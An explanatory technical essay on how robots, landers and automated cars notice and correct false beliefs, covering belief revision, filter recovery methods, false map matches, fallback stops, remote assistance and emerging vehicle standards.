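Suppose a robot takes a cup from a shelf, puts it on a table, and later finds no cup there. The robot believed that its grasp had worked, that it had put the cup on this table, and that nobody had moved it since. At least one of these beliefs has to go. A designer might rank the explanations like this, with 1 as the most plausible:

| Explanation | Rank | Was the robot wrong earlier? | Where to look |
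|---|---|---|---|
| The grasp failed | 1 | Yes | The shelf |
| Someone moved the cup | 2 | No | Anywhere |
| The robot misremembers where it put the cup | 3 | Yes | Other surfaces |

With this ranking, the robot gives up the belief that its grasp worked and keeps the other two.

If the grasp failed, the robot has to revise a belief that was wrong from the start. It should also withdraw whatever it concluded from that belief, for example that the shelf is empty and the task is finished. If someone moved the cup, the robot's belief was right at first but is now out of date. Theorists call changing an outdated belief an update and have separate postulates for it.

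Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues, in *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, describe an agent that, after updating a belief, believes it used to be right and, after revising one, believes it used to be mistaken. In their example, an agent walks into a room where it believes the light is off and finds it on. The agent updates its belief about its own location and revises its belief about the light. It can be sure it was mistaken about the light because, in this account, only the agent's own actions change the world. A robot in a shared kitchen cannot assume this, because other people also change things there.

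The success postulate rules out a fourth explanation, that the cup is on the table and the camera missed it. A probabilistic model can include this possibility. The table below assumes that the camera misses a cup on the table 5% of the time, never reports a cup that isn't there, and makes errors that are independent from one look to the next.

| Explanation | Before looking | After one "no cup" report | After two |
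|---|---|---|---|
| The cup is on the table | 92% | 37% | 3% |
| The grasp failed | 5% | 40% | 61% |
| Someone moved the cup | 2% | 16% | 24% |
| The robot misremembers | 1% | 8% | 12% |

After one report, the camera is nearly as likely to have missed the cup as the grasp is to have failed, so looking again is more useful than going to the shelf. The robot should look from a different angle, because whatever hid the cup the first time could hide it again.

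Delgrande combines the two approaches in an agent that stores a probability for each state. The agent selects the most probable states, stopping once their total probability passes a threshold, and accepts as plain beliefs whatever is true in all of them. It may therefore not believe the first report from an unreliable sensor, but it will come to believe a report that it receives often enough.

### Actions that may have failed

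The robot can fall back on "the grasp failed" only if it has kept that possibility in memory. In *Belief Revision with Sensing and Fallible Actions*, Delgrande and Levesque work out how an agent could do this using the situation calculus, a logical language in which each situation is a complete history of actions from some starting state. The agent stores many possible histories, each with a rank, and believes whatever is true in all those of rank 0.

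When the agent acts, it extends its histories with the action it intended and leaves their ranks unchanged. It also adds versions in which something else happened, or nothing did, and gives them worse ranks than any existing history. When it senses something, it lowers the ranks of the histories that fit the observation until the best of them reaches 0, and gives the rest higher (worse) ranks than those.

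In Delgrande and Levesque's example, an agent tries to paint an object red without knowing its original colour. The attempt fails, and the agent then checks the colour.

| History | Rank after painting | Rank after sensing "not red" |
|---|---|---|
| Not red at first, painting worked | 0 | 2 |
| Red at first, painting worked | 0 | 2 |
| Not red at first, painting failed | 1 | 0 |
| Red at first, painting failed | 1 | 3 |

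After painting, the agent believes that the object is red. Only one history fits the sensor's report, so the agent concludes that the painting failed and that the object was not red to begin with.

The agent keeps the other histories in case later information supports them. In Shapiro and colleagues' account, the agent instead deletes every history that conflicts with a sensor report. Delgrande and Levesque point out that two contradictory reports would then make its beliefs inconsistent. No later evidence can restore a deleted history, just as none can restore a state to which a Bayes filter has given a probability of zero.

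Delgrande and Levesque assume that the agent always believes the latest information. If it senses that an object is not red and someone then tells it that the object is red, it believes the person. They note that a designer could rank sensors above hearsay instead. The assumption has the opposite weakness to a validation gate, since one bad reading can overturn a well-supported belief.

### Explaining a failed delivery

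Gspandl, Pill and colleagues, in *Belief Management for High-Level Robot Programs*, tested a similar idea on simulated delivery robots. When a sensor contradicts the robot's beliefs, the program looks for changes to the recorded history that would explain the reading. It can replace an action with a failed version or insert an event that the robot did not cause. If a letter is missing on arrival, for example, the robot may have failed to pick it up, someone may have taken it on the way, or the sensor may be wrong. The program assigns a penalty to each change, adopts the explanation with the lowest penalty, and keeps some others in reserve.

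The robots had to deliver three objects in a building with 59 rooms. In the easiest setting, 40% of pickups failed, and in another 20% the robots picked up the wrong object. The hardest setting added failed drops, sensing errors and other agents that took objects from them.

| Setting | Sensor data available | Missions completed without diagnosis | Missions completed with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
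| Easiest | After every action | 100% | 100% |
| Easiest | After every third action | 31% | 99% |
| Hardest | After every action | 6% | 77% |
| Hardest | After every third action | 3% | 52% |

Diagnosis helped most when the robot received sensor data less often or when more things could go wrong. It also took much longer to compute. In the hardest setting, with sensor data after every action, the average run took 845 seconds with diagnosis and about 29 seconds without it.

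The number of possible explanations grows exponentially with the length of the history. If each action can fail in one way and one outside event can follow it, each step has four versions. A typical mission of 40 actions then has 4⁴⁰ possible histories, or about 10²⁴. The program can avoid considering most of them by assuming that few things went wrong. With at most two faults or outside events, Gspandl and colleagues' formula gives no more than 3,280 altered histories.

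### What robots have used

Some real robots have used parts of this theory. In *Have another look*, Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues built a mobile robot that used a camera to search for gas bottles. If it was looking for a marked bottle and saw one with no visible mark, it paused its main plan. It then listed the possible explanations, gave each a degree of possibility, and planned a route to view the bottle from other sides. The method could not resolve cases where two bottles matched the description completely, because looking again would not distinguish them.

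Most current robots store probabilities, sometimes with rules that resemble belief revision. *Belief Consistency Between Foundation-Model Evidence and Geometric Perception in Persistent Robotic Maps* (Heckman, Biggie and colleagues, 2026) cites AGM but keeps a probability distribution for each claim in a robot's map, such as "this object is a car". A vision-language model, which describes images in words, proposes the claims. The map rejects any claim that a separate perception system contradicts at that moment. If a claim would change a belief sharply, the map holds it back until more evidence arrives. If none arrives within a time limit, the claim counts for a quarter of its normal weight. The map also logs every update so that the robot can later remove one that turns out to be wrong.

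On recorded drives, 99.7% of the objects that the map accepted as cars really were cars, compared with 43.9% without the contradiction check. However, the checking system in that test used the dataset's correct labels, the same labels used to score the result. With an ordinary image-labelling program as the checker, the figure for cars was still 98.3%, but the share of traffic signs that the map found fell from 88% to 53%. The rule always favours the checking system, so if that system is wrong, the map rejects correct claims.

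Probabilistic methods dominate mainly because a robot's evidence is plentiful and noisy. A filter can combine hundreds of weak readings, while an agent that follows the success postulate has to believe each reading as it arrives. Position and speed also vary continuously, so there is no short list of sentences to revise. The amount of computation matters too. A Kalman filter does the same amount at every step, but the number of possible action histories grows with each action.

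Belief revision is more useful for discrete events, such as a failed grasp, where the robot has to withdraw several conclusions at once. A probabilistic program can do this too if it stores the alternative explanations and records which conclusions depend on which events. Many programs keep only the current best estimate, so they cannot go back to an explanation they have discarded.

Both approaches can choose only among the explanations their designers included. Gspandl and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to model every fault and its effects in advance. Antonante and colleagues suggest adding an "unknown failure" to the list. A lander's software could then at least detect that none of its specific explanations fits the readings, but it would still have no reliable altitude.

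## How can the estimate be brought back to the truth?

A machine that detects that its estimate is probably wrong can respond in several ways, ranging from keeping the estimate but lowering its stated confidence to discarding the estimate and starting again. Discarding more usually speeds up recovery from a large error, but it also does more damage if the estimate was right.

### Enlarging the covariance

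A Kalman filter gives its sensors too little weight when its covariance is too small. The simplest repair is to make the covariance larger, which engineers call covariance inflation. This doesn't change the estimate until the next sensor readings arrive and move it.

In the earlier example, the gated filter's estimate was 3,000 m from the truth, and its gate would reject correct readings for about 28 hours. If the software instead doubles the variance P after every rejection, the gate rejects 18 readings and accepts the nineteenth, less than two seconds after the error appeared. P is then so large that the gain is almost 1, and the estimate jumps to within about 5 m of the truth, which is the sensor's usual error.

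Under the same rule, if a faulty sensor reports one false value for two seconds, the estimate jumps to that value just as readily. Inflating P more slowly gives more protection. If P grows by 10% per rejection, the gate stays closed for 117 readings, or about 12 seconds. By choosing the growth rate, the designer sets how long a sensor fault can last before the filter accepts it.

Inflation must also increase the uncertainty of the quantity that is wrong. Increasing the altitude uncertainty in Schiaparelli's software would not have helped, because the software would still have used the wrong attitude to convert each radar range into an altitude.

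### Forgetting old data

A filter can also give old readings steadily less weight. If it multiplies the weight of all past readings by 0.98 whenever a new one arrives, a reading counts for half as much after about 34 more readings. A Kalman filter can do this by dividing its covariance, P, by 0.98 at every step, so this method, called forgetting, is a form of covariance inflation.

The table covers the earlier filter, which has no process noise. Its estimate was off by 10 m after something moved the vehicle at the hundredth reading.

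| Weight that old readings keep at each step | Readings until the error is 1 m or less | Long-run jitter from sensor noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no forgetting) | 900 | Shrinks towards zero |
| 98% | 108 | 0.5 m |
| 90% | 22 | 1.1 m |
| 50% | 4 | 2.9 m |

Forgetting causes trouble when new readings carry no information. A robot parked beside a long blank wall cannot measure its position along the wall, but the filter keeps discounting earlier information. If it discounts by 2% per step, the variance grows about 600 million times in 1,000 steps, after which a single bad reading can move the estimate almost anywhere. Forgetting can also remove the evidence that would correct a belief, as it did when Uber's software dropped a pedestrian's past positions each time it changed the pedestrian's label.

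### Adding random particles

A particle filter with no guesses near the truth needs new ones. The simplest remedy, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes, is to add some random particles at every step. These waste computation and disturb the estimate while the robot is right, so Augmented Monte Carlo Localization adds them only when readings fit worse than they used to:

share of random particles = max(0, 1 − w_fast / w_slow)

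Here w_fast and w_slow are short-run and long-run averages of how well the readings fit the particles. Each update moves w_fast perhaps a tenth of the way towards the newest value, and w_slow a thousandth. If the fit is normally 0.8 and has recently been 0.2, the program replaces 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75% of the particles with random ones. If the recent fit is as good as usual, it adds none. The program must measure the fit before rescaling the weights to sum to one, because rescaled weights have the same average however bad the fit is.

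The rule works for a limited time because w_slow gradually adjusts to a long-lasting error. If the fit stays at 0.2, w_slow falls towards 0.2 too. At ten updates a second, the random share drops from 75% to 52% after 100 seconds and to 13% after five minutes.

Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar (2026) used this rule in *Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments*, for the simulated drone that recovered in 2.9 seconds instead of 16.9. They capped the random share at 30% so most particles always came from the existing estimate.

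A robot may have this protection switched off. Nav2's *configuring amcl*, the manual for a widely used navigation program, lists both averaging rates as zero by default. At zero, the averages never change, so the program never adds random particles. The manual suggests 0.1 and 0.001 as good values, and Ekumen's *AmclParams Struct Reference* lists those values as the defaults in another version of the program.

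Random particles also have to land near the robot's true position and heading, which is less likely on a large map. If a particle is useful only within half a metre and 15 degrees of the truth, spreading 2,000 particles, Nav2's default maximum, evenly over the map will produce on average about 6.5 useful ones in a 20 m² laboratory, 1.9 in a 70 m² apartment and 0.2 on a 600 m² floor. This may explain why Nav2's particle filter recovered less often on larger maps when Bilevich and colleagues tested it in places of those sizes.

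### Keeping several hypotheses

Software does not have to rediscover the correct explanation if it has kept that explanation as an alternative. Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps several explanations by running a separate filter for each and updating their probabilities.

A robot might assign a 99% probability to being in the east corridor of a building and 1% to being in the west corridor. Its distance sensor has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A filter that assumes the east corridor predicts a wall 5 m ahead, a filter that assumes the west corridor predicts one at 3.5 m, and the sensor reports 3.6 m. The reading fits the west corridor about 49 times as well, so the probability of "west" rises to 33%. Another reading of 3.6 m raises it to 96%. A single filter that considered only the east corridor would have accepted the first reading, which is 2.8 standard deviations from its prediction,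 and shifted its estimate along the wrong corridor.

The drawback is the number of hypotheses. If each reading could come from any of three identical doors, ten readings allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. The software has to merge or delete most of them, and it may delete the right one.

*Tackling the Kidnapped Robot Problem via Sparse Feasible Hypothesis Sampling* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the same risk in programs that search a whole map for the robot. These programs compare the sensor scan with a limited number of candidate positions. If the candidate closest to the robot's true position is slightly off, it may score poorly and be discarded. The paper's own program divides the candidates into batches of 200 and keeps the best 20 from each, so a candidate near the true position competes only with the others in its batch.

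An interacting multiple model filter uses several models of how something moves. To track a pedestrian, it might run one filter that assumes she is standing and another that assumes she is walking. Before each reading, it transfers some probability between the models and blends their estimates to allow for the chance that she has just started or stopped walking.

In the table, the tracker starts with a 99.9% probability that the pedestrian is standing, but she has begun to walk. Each reading is ten times as likely if she is walking as if she is standing.

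| Readings since she began to walk | Probability of "walking", 5% chance of a switch per step | Probability of "walking", no switching allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 35% | 1% |
| 2 | 85% | 9% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% |

With the switching chance, the probability of "walking" is at least 5% before each reading, however long she has stood still. It also makes the tracker easier to mislead, since one bad reading of the same strength would raise "walking" to 35% when she had not moved. The blending makes this kind of filter unsuitable for choosing between distant places, because the average of positions in two corridors may be a point inside the wall between them.

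### Withdrawing a false loop closure

To repair a map bent by a false loop closure, the mapping program has to withdraw the closure and recompute the robot's past positions.

One method, switchable constraints, gives each closure a switch, s, that ranges from 0 (off) to 1 (on). The program chooses the switches and the positions together, to make a total as small as possible. Each closure contributes

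s² × mismatch² + penalty × (1 − s)²

where the mismatch is in standard deviations. All the switches start at 1. *AEROS* (2021) explains why the penalty is necessary: without it, the program would reduce the total by turning off every closure, including the correct ones.

In the earlier example of a corridor of ten 1 m steps, the robot mistakes the far door for the near one. If every link is accurate to about 10 cm and the penalty is 1, keeping the false match adds 909 to the total and turning it off adds 1, so the program turns it off and the corridor returns to its proper length. After a 1,000-step drive, keeping a match that is wrong by 10 m adds about 10, which is still more than the penalty. After 20,000 steps it adds only 0.5, so the false match stays. The robot's own measurements would typically have drifted by 14 m over that distance, so a 10 m contradiction is weak evidence against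 the match.

Switchable constraints add an unknown for every closure, which slows the calculation. A related method, dynamic covariance scaling, computes the weight directly from the current mismatch:

s = min(1, 2 × penalty / (penalty + mismatch²))

With a penalty of 1, a closure that is off by one standard deviation keeps its full weight, and one that is off by ten keeps about 2%. *rWiFiSLAM* (2022) also uses a scaling factor to reduce the weight of false matches, in an indoor system that recognises places from WiFi signals. The program then relies more on the path measured by motion sensors.

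That reliance is a weakness if the measured path is wrong. *Convex Relaxations for Pose Graph Optimization with Outliers* (2018) simulated a case in which some of the links between consecutive positions were also false. Dynamic covariance scaling started from the resulting path and turned off correct links that disagreed with it, much as a validation gate can reject correct measurements that disagree with a false belief.

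Olivastri and colleagues compared several methods on four flat maps based on real robot data, to which they added false closures between random places. They counted a run as a success if the final path's typical error was below 0.75 m. Their own program, TACO, tests each new closure against a small part of the map. After every ten it accepts, it attaches switches to those ten and withdraws any that no longer fit.

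| Method | Success with 10% of closures false | Success with 50% false | Average time per new closure, 50% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchable constraints | 100% | 95% | 3.6 s |
| Dynamic covariance scaling | 100% | 92.5% | 3.5 s |
| TACO without the later check | 90% | 67.5% | 0.05 s |
| TACO | 100% | 90% | 0.05 s |

The later check made a large difference and added almost no time. When 90% of closures were false on three of the maps, switchable constraints still succeeded in 87% of runs, dynamic covariance scaling in 60% and TACO in 53%.

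TACO does not retest a closure that has passed the later check, and it cannot restore a correct closure it has removed. The false closures in these tests were random, so they rarely agreed with one another. In a garage with identical levels, many false closures could support the same wrong map, which would make them harder to detect.

### Restarting from scratch

Relocalisation discards the old position and searches the map again. The method that Bilevich and colleagues tested does this continuously, so it needs no alarm to start the search. The robot takes 16 distance readings. The program divides all possible positions and headings into boxes, discards each box where too few readings would match the map, splits the remaining boxes and repeats. It requires only 70% to 80% of the readings to match, because people and moved furniture affect some of them.

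This search can leave several candidate positions, so the program compares them with the robot's measured motion until one is clearly the best match. After each kidnapping, the program took under a second to find the robot in the laboratory, 12.3 seconds on average in the apartment and 15.7 seconds on the building floor. The robot drove slowly forward during the search to help tell similar places apart. If moving obstacles block too many readings, the program can lose the robot's position until they pass.

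Zhang and colleagues tested relocalisation from a single lidar scan while the robot stood still. They placed it at eight positions in each of two buildings and ran each method 20 times per position. A run succeeded if it found the position to within 0.5 m and the heading to within 30 degrees in at most 30 seconds.

| Method | Success on a floor of offices, laboratories and halls | Success on a floor of long corridors |
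|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' program | 83% | 86% |
| Global search in Cartographer, a mapping program | 56% | 60% |
| Particle filter with 8,000 particles | 16% | 6% |

Their program averaged about one second on the first floor and half a second on the other. When Cartographer succeeded, it usually took 10 to 30 seconds. The particle filter was at a disadvantage because it normally relies on the robot's movement to separate good guesses from bad ones.

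At one position in each building, the new program did far worse than its average, succeeding in only 10% of runs in one building and 5% in the other. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to places that look alike in a single scan. A faster computer would not help there, and they recommend moving the robot or tracking several hypotheses.

Restarting from only the latest scan also discards the old estimate, which might have helped. A robot that has just driven from the lift into the east corridor, for example, would lose its evidence against being in the west one.

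A restart can instead replace the starting belief and keep the observations. *Mixed Logical Inference and Probabilistic Planning for Robots in Unreliable Worlds* (Zhang, Sridharan and Wyatt, 2015) describes a robot that searches for objects using stored facts and defaults, such as "books are usually in the study". The robot keeps a stored fact about an object's location until explicit evidence contradicts it. When the stored facts change, the program calculates new starting probabilities and combines them with everything the robot has observed during the search. The robot therefore does not have to search the same shelves again when its first assumption turns out to be wrong.

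### Moving to get better evidence

A robot with several hypotheses can calculate what each one predicts for every view it could take, then choose the view where the predictions differ most. If the east and west corridors have identical walls but different door numbers, more readings of the walls won't help the robot work out which corridor it is in, so it turns towards a door.

*Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (Berntzen, Fatima and Moonen, 2026) tests this kind of recovery on a simulated robot that follows a painted line. When the line disappears, the robot turns on the spot for up to two seconds and accepts looser colour matches. It resumes driving only after it detects the line in five consecutive camera frames. If turning fails, it drives back to a stored position where it last saw the line and searches again, for up to three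 rounds.

The robot recovered from 103 of 119 losses, in a median of 3.26 seconds. Turning alone was enough in 34 cases and usually took less than a second. The other 69 recoveries required driving back and took between two and nine seconds. Turning alone accounted for 24 of 45 recoveries on a course with narrow turns, but only 2 of 20 on an oval, where the line usually left the camera's view completely.

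In some of the 16 failures, errors in the robot's estimate of its own movement sent it farther from the line. An action meant to correct one belief can therefore fail because another belief is wrong. The robot had also detected that it had lost the line, so these tests measured recovery from missing evidence, not from a confident false belief.

In *Long-term Autonomous Mobile Manipulation under Uncertainty* (Lanighan and Grupen, 2019), a physical robot tidied a room while an experimenter moved, added or removed objects 37 times. The robot could change its viewpoint or handle an object to reduce its uncertainty, and it took a higher-level action only once its beliefs about the space and the objects were certain enough. Over nearly four and a half hours, it carried out 154 actions and needed human help nine times.

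Only one of the nine failures followed from a disturbance. The program's map of occupied space showed little evidence of anything at a certain spot, but a coding error kept the part that identified objects from updating its belief, so the robot grasped empty air. After Lanighan and Grupen fixed the error, no disturbance caused a failure.

### When a reset destroys a correct belief

A repair method triggered by readings that don't match the map can also be triggered when the readings are wrong and the estimate is right. In Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar's tests, moving obstacles blocked some of the drone's four distance sensors. The readings then matched the map poorly, so the recovery rule scattered particles across the room even though the drone had not lost track of its position.

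The table gives each version's average position error in the worst of four simulated cases and on data recorded during a real flight and replayed afterwards.

| Version of the particle filter | Simulation | Real flight data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 12.3 cm | 9.6 cm |
| With random particles | 73.3 cm | 18.6 cm |
| With rejection of readings that don't fit the map | 5.3 cm | 7.4 cm |
| With both | 5.2 cm | 7.4 cm |

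Rejecting suspicious readings before measuring the fit prevented the false resets. However, the program checks each reading against its previous position estimate, so it has the usual weakness of a validation gate. If the estimate is badly wrong, the program may reject all four readings. It then leaves both averages unchanged and adds no random particles, even though the drone needs them to recover. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar report that this happened rarely. They suggest counting consecutive updates in which the program rejects every reading and, after a set number, temporarily accepting all readings.

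A safer reset runs the old and new estimates side by side and switches to the new one only if it predicts later readings better. Those readings should not all come from the sensor that triggered the reset, because a distance sensor stuck at 2 m agrees with an estimate that puts a stationary robot 2 m from the wall. Driving half a metre towards the wall exposes the fault, since a working sensor would report 1.5 m. A sensor that always reads 1 m too far would pass this test, and only a different sensor or a known landmark could reveal its error.

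## What should the machine do while it is unsure?

A machine that has detected a conflict between its beliefs may need seconds or minutes to determine which is true. It has to act in the meantime, because a car is still moving or standing in traffic, and a lander is still descending. The best action may not be the one that suits the most probable belief.

### How an improbable belief can decide the action

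Suppose an automated car has hit something and stopped in its lane. Its software estimates a 5% probability that a person is lying underneath. The car can stay put or pull over.

Let staying put cost 1 unit, for the delay and the risk that another vehicle runs into the car. Pulling over costs nothing if nobody is underneath and 1,000 units if the car drags a person. The expected costs are:

staying put: 1

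pulling over: 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 0 = 50

Staying put has one-fiftieth the expected harm of pulling over, even though there is probably nobody under the car. The car should pull over only if the probability that someone is underneath is below 0.1%. This threshold is the harm of staying put divided by the harm of dragging someone, so it depends on where the car has stopped. The harm figures in the table are invented, and choosing real ones is a value judgement.

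| Where the car has stopped | Cost of staying put | Stay put if the probability is above | Choice at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | 1 | 0.1% | Stay put |
| Street with an ambulance waiting behind | 20 | 2% | Stay put |
| Freeway, just past a bend | 100 | 10% | Pull over |

A planner will pull over in all three places if it receives only "nobody underneath", without the 5%, or if its software doesn't include the possibility of a trapped person.

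The car can also gather more evidence. Suppose it asks a remote assistant who notices a trapped person 95% of the time and raises a false alarm 1% of the time. If the assistant answers "clear", the probability that someone is trapped falls from 5% to 0.27%, which is still too high to move on the quiet street. A second "clear" from an assistant whose errors are independent lowers it to 0.013%, and the car can go. But two assistants watching the same video may both miss a person whom the camera doesn't show.

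### The minimal risk condition

An automated car's standard response to trouble is to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3, the car drives itself but may ask a person to take over, and that person is responsible for reaching the condition. At Levels 4 and 5, the driving system must be able to reach it alone. It may stop in its current path, leave the traffic lanes or return to a depot.

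Koopman objects that the term "minimal risk condition" overstates what its definition requires, which is a stable stop, not the least risky one available. *J3016* also excludes safety from its scope. Cruise's robotaxi, for example, had already stopped before it tried to pull over and dragged a woman. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should establish where every vulnerable road user is, including under the car, before it moves. A brief wait for remote staff is worth the disruption to traffic.

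Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, argues in a 2022 essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that if the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a particular system can manage, then any system that can reliably stop qualifies as Level 4. Smith would distinguish the stop a car can make in its present state from the stop a working driving system should achieve in the same vehicle on the same road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may meet both standards. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors that would show whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may be the best the car can do, but its driving system has still failed.

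A false belief may also prevent the fallback from starting. In *J3016*, a fallback is triggered when a malfunction affects driving or when the vehicle leaves the conditions the system was designed for. According to Koopman, the external investigators found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise crash. If a car's parts are working, a confident false belief won't trigger a fallback until something else exposes the error.

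### Stopping and slowing

A car that doubts its map or its tracks should choose a stopping manoeuvre that doesn't rely on them. The simplest stops depend on the fewest beliefs. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) classifies the manoeuvres that lead to a minimal risk condition and sets requirements for the two simplest, a straight stop and an in-lane stop. A car has to know where its lane is to stop in it, and to reach the shoulder it also has to know that the path across is clear.

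The best way to stop also depends on the setting. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, suggests that a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once.

Slowing down gives the car more time to collect evidence. A car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) and braking at 7 m/s² needs 29 m to stop. If it first detects a doubtful object 60 m ahead and takes ten readings a second, it has time for about 16 readings before it must brake. At 10 m/s it needs 7 m to stop and has time for about 53 readings. Slowing works best when the doubt arises early and concerns something ahead, and it cannot help a person who is already under the car.

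A machine does not need to stop every time it is unsure. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. If a brief positioning error makes such a car appear to have left its permitted area, it may continue once it has confirmed that it is still inside. But it must go directly to a minimal risk condition after "recognised" damage or misuse, so this rule depends on the car detecting the damage. The regulation also includes a test in which the car must not set off when an object is close to it.

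### Handing over to a person

A Level 3 system must keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks a person to take over. At 30 m/s (67 mph), a car travels 150 m in five seconds. The software therefore has to detect its error well before the car reaches a hazard, and a persistent false belief makes early detection unlikely. In the Tempe crash, Uber's car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before impact.

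The person must also be ready to take control. After that crash, the NTSB (2019) recommended that NHTSA check whether companies testing automated cars monitor their operators' attention adequately. It also asked Arizona to require each company to provide a plan for preventing crashes when an operator is inattentive. New UN rules apply a similar principle to production cars, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. The system must check that the person is ready before transferring control, and bring the car to a safe state itself if nobody responds.

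### Asking remote staff

Remote assistants usually answer a car's questions or approve its plans instead of steering it. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports figures from companies that use remote assistants. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and the longest worst-case delay was 500 milliseconds. No US federal standard limits the delay. At 500 milliseconds each way, a car travelling at 45 mph covers 20 m before an answer arrives, even if the assistant replies instantly. Remote help is therefore best suited to a car that has already stopped. Several companies said that their cars often respond to a lost connection by seeking a minimal risk condition, which requires the cars to rely on their own beliefs again.

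A remote assistant also needs to see the right part of the scene. Koopman reports that the first clip Cruise's assistants received lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. A longer clip arrived about three minutes after the impact and also left out the dragging. The live connection came too late, so an assistant can prevent this kind of harm only if the car waits for an answer.

The machine should treat an assistant's answer as evidence rather than a command. All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office doubts this because a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus, acting on an assistant's wrong answer.

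Staff numbers also limit how many cars can get help at once. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for about 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If a shared error made 5% of the cars ask for help at the same time, those 70 assistants would have about 150 requests to handle.

A Waymo car in Santa Monica responded more safely after it struck a child. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately and stayed there. A remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. The child had got up and walked away with minor injuries, so the crash did not test whether the car would have detected someone underneath it.

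### An emergency brake with its own belief

Handing over and asking for help both require the main software to detect signs of a problem. An independent emergency brake can act even when the main software detects none. It needs its own sensor and program, and the ability to override the main software's brake commands.

Such a brake only needs to detect whether the car is about to hit something solid. Unlike the main software, it doesn't have to decide whether the object is a bicycle or predict where a bicycle would normally go. The changing labels in Tempe would not have affected it, as long as it made its own estimate of the object's position and motion.

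An independent brake still has to trade delay against false alarms. From 45 mph, it has to act at least 29 m from an obstacle to avoid it, and the earlier it acts, the more often it will stop for something harmless. A brake that relies on forward-facing sensors also cannot detect a person under the car. Protecting that person would take a sensor that covers the space underneath and can keep the car from moving.

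*J3016* includes a separate function, called a failure mitigation strategy, that stops the vehicle in its path if the driving system is incapacitated or a person fails to respond to a takeover request. A driving system with a confident false belief is still controlling the car, so this function would not activate. An emergency brake therefore needs a trigger based on the road ahead, not on the health of the main computer.

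### Machines that cannot stop

A lander has no safe stopping point on the way down. Hovering above the Moon for one minute takes as much fuel as changing speed by 97 m/s, and most robotic landers cannot climb back to orbit. The closest equivalent to a safe stop is waiting in orbit before the descent while engineers check the lander's sensors.

Once the descent has begun, the software can treat irreversible actions more cautiously than reversible ones. Schiaparelli's software dropped the parachute and shut off the thrusters on the basis of one false altitude. Shutting off the thrusters 3.7 km up destroyed the lander, whereas a few extra seconds of thrust at the surface would have wasted fuel and perhaps made the touchdown rougher. That difference in harm justifies requiring a second, independent sign of the ground before the thrusters shut off.

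A lander that is unsure whether it has touched down can sometimes check by briefly cutting its engine. On the Moon, its accelerometer reads 1.6 m/s² both during descent at constant speed and at rest on the surface, so that reading alone can't settle the question. If the engine cuts out for half a second, the reading stays at 1.6 m/s² on the surface but drops to zero in free fall. A lander still in flight falls about 20 cm farther than it otherwise would during the test and gains 0.8 m/s of downward speed, so its engine must restart reliably.

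An aircraft cannot stop in the air, but it can often fly in a way that doesn't depend on the doubtful belief. When airspeed readings disagree, pilots set a nose angle and engine power known to keep the aircraft flying safely. While the fuel lasts, they can look for the faulty sensor or divert to another airport.

### What standards and regulators require

Two safety standards address this problem by setting requirements for the development process. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It calls their causes functional insufficiencies, and one example is a detector that misses pedestrians in low sun. Developers must look for the conditions that trigger these hazards and reduce the resulting risk. UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe. Neither standard sets the probability at which a car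 should stop, so developers have to choose and defend their own thresholds.

The UN's vehicle-standards forum took a similar approach when it adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must have a safety case and monitor their cars in service (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). An earlier draft required a system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026).

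The UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which avoids claiming that the risk is minimal. They don't specify where the car should stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which the car could stop in the lane, on the shoulder, beyond a highway exit or in the nearest parking spot. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the draft would not require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe place, or a conflict with other road users on the way to a stop, as a failure to reach the condition. Such cases would show whether a fallback had made matters worse.

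US regulators have so far demanded results without prescribing a method. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers that driverless cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters and had driven into active emergency scenes. It called the inability to handle such scenes a functional insufficiency, said they are not rare edge cases, and announced meetings to hear the companies' solutions. The letter sets no technical test or time limit. The agency says in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it has begun work on national performance standards and on its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017.

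### The cost of needless stops

A car that stops whenever it is unsure can endanger people elsewhere. AI Directory's *First responders say Waymo robotaxis delays emergencies* reports that a driverless car blocked an ambulance in Austin for about two minutes and that San Francisco's fire chief said Waymo cars frequently blocked fire station exits. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly after a collision.

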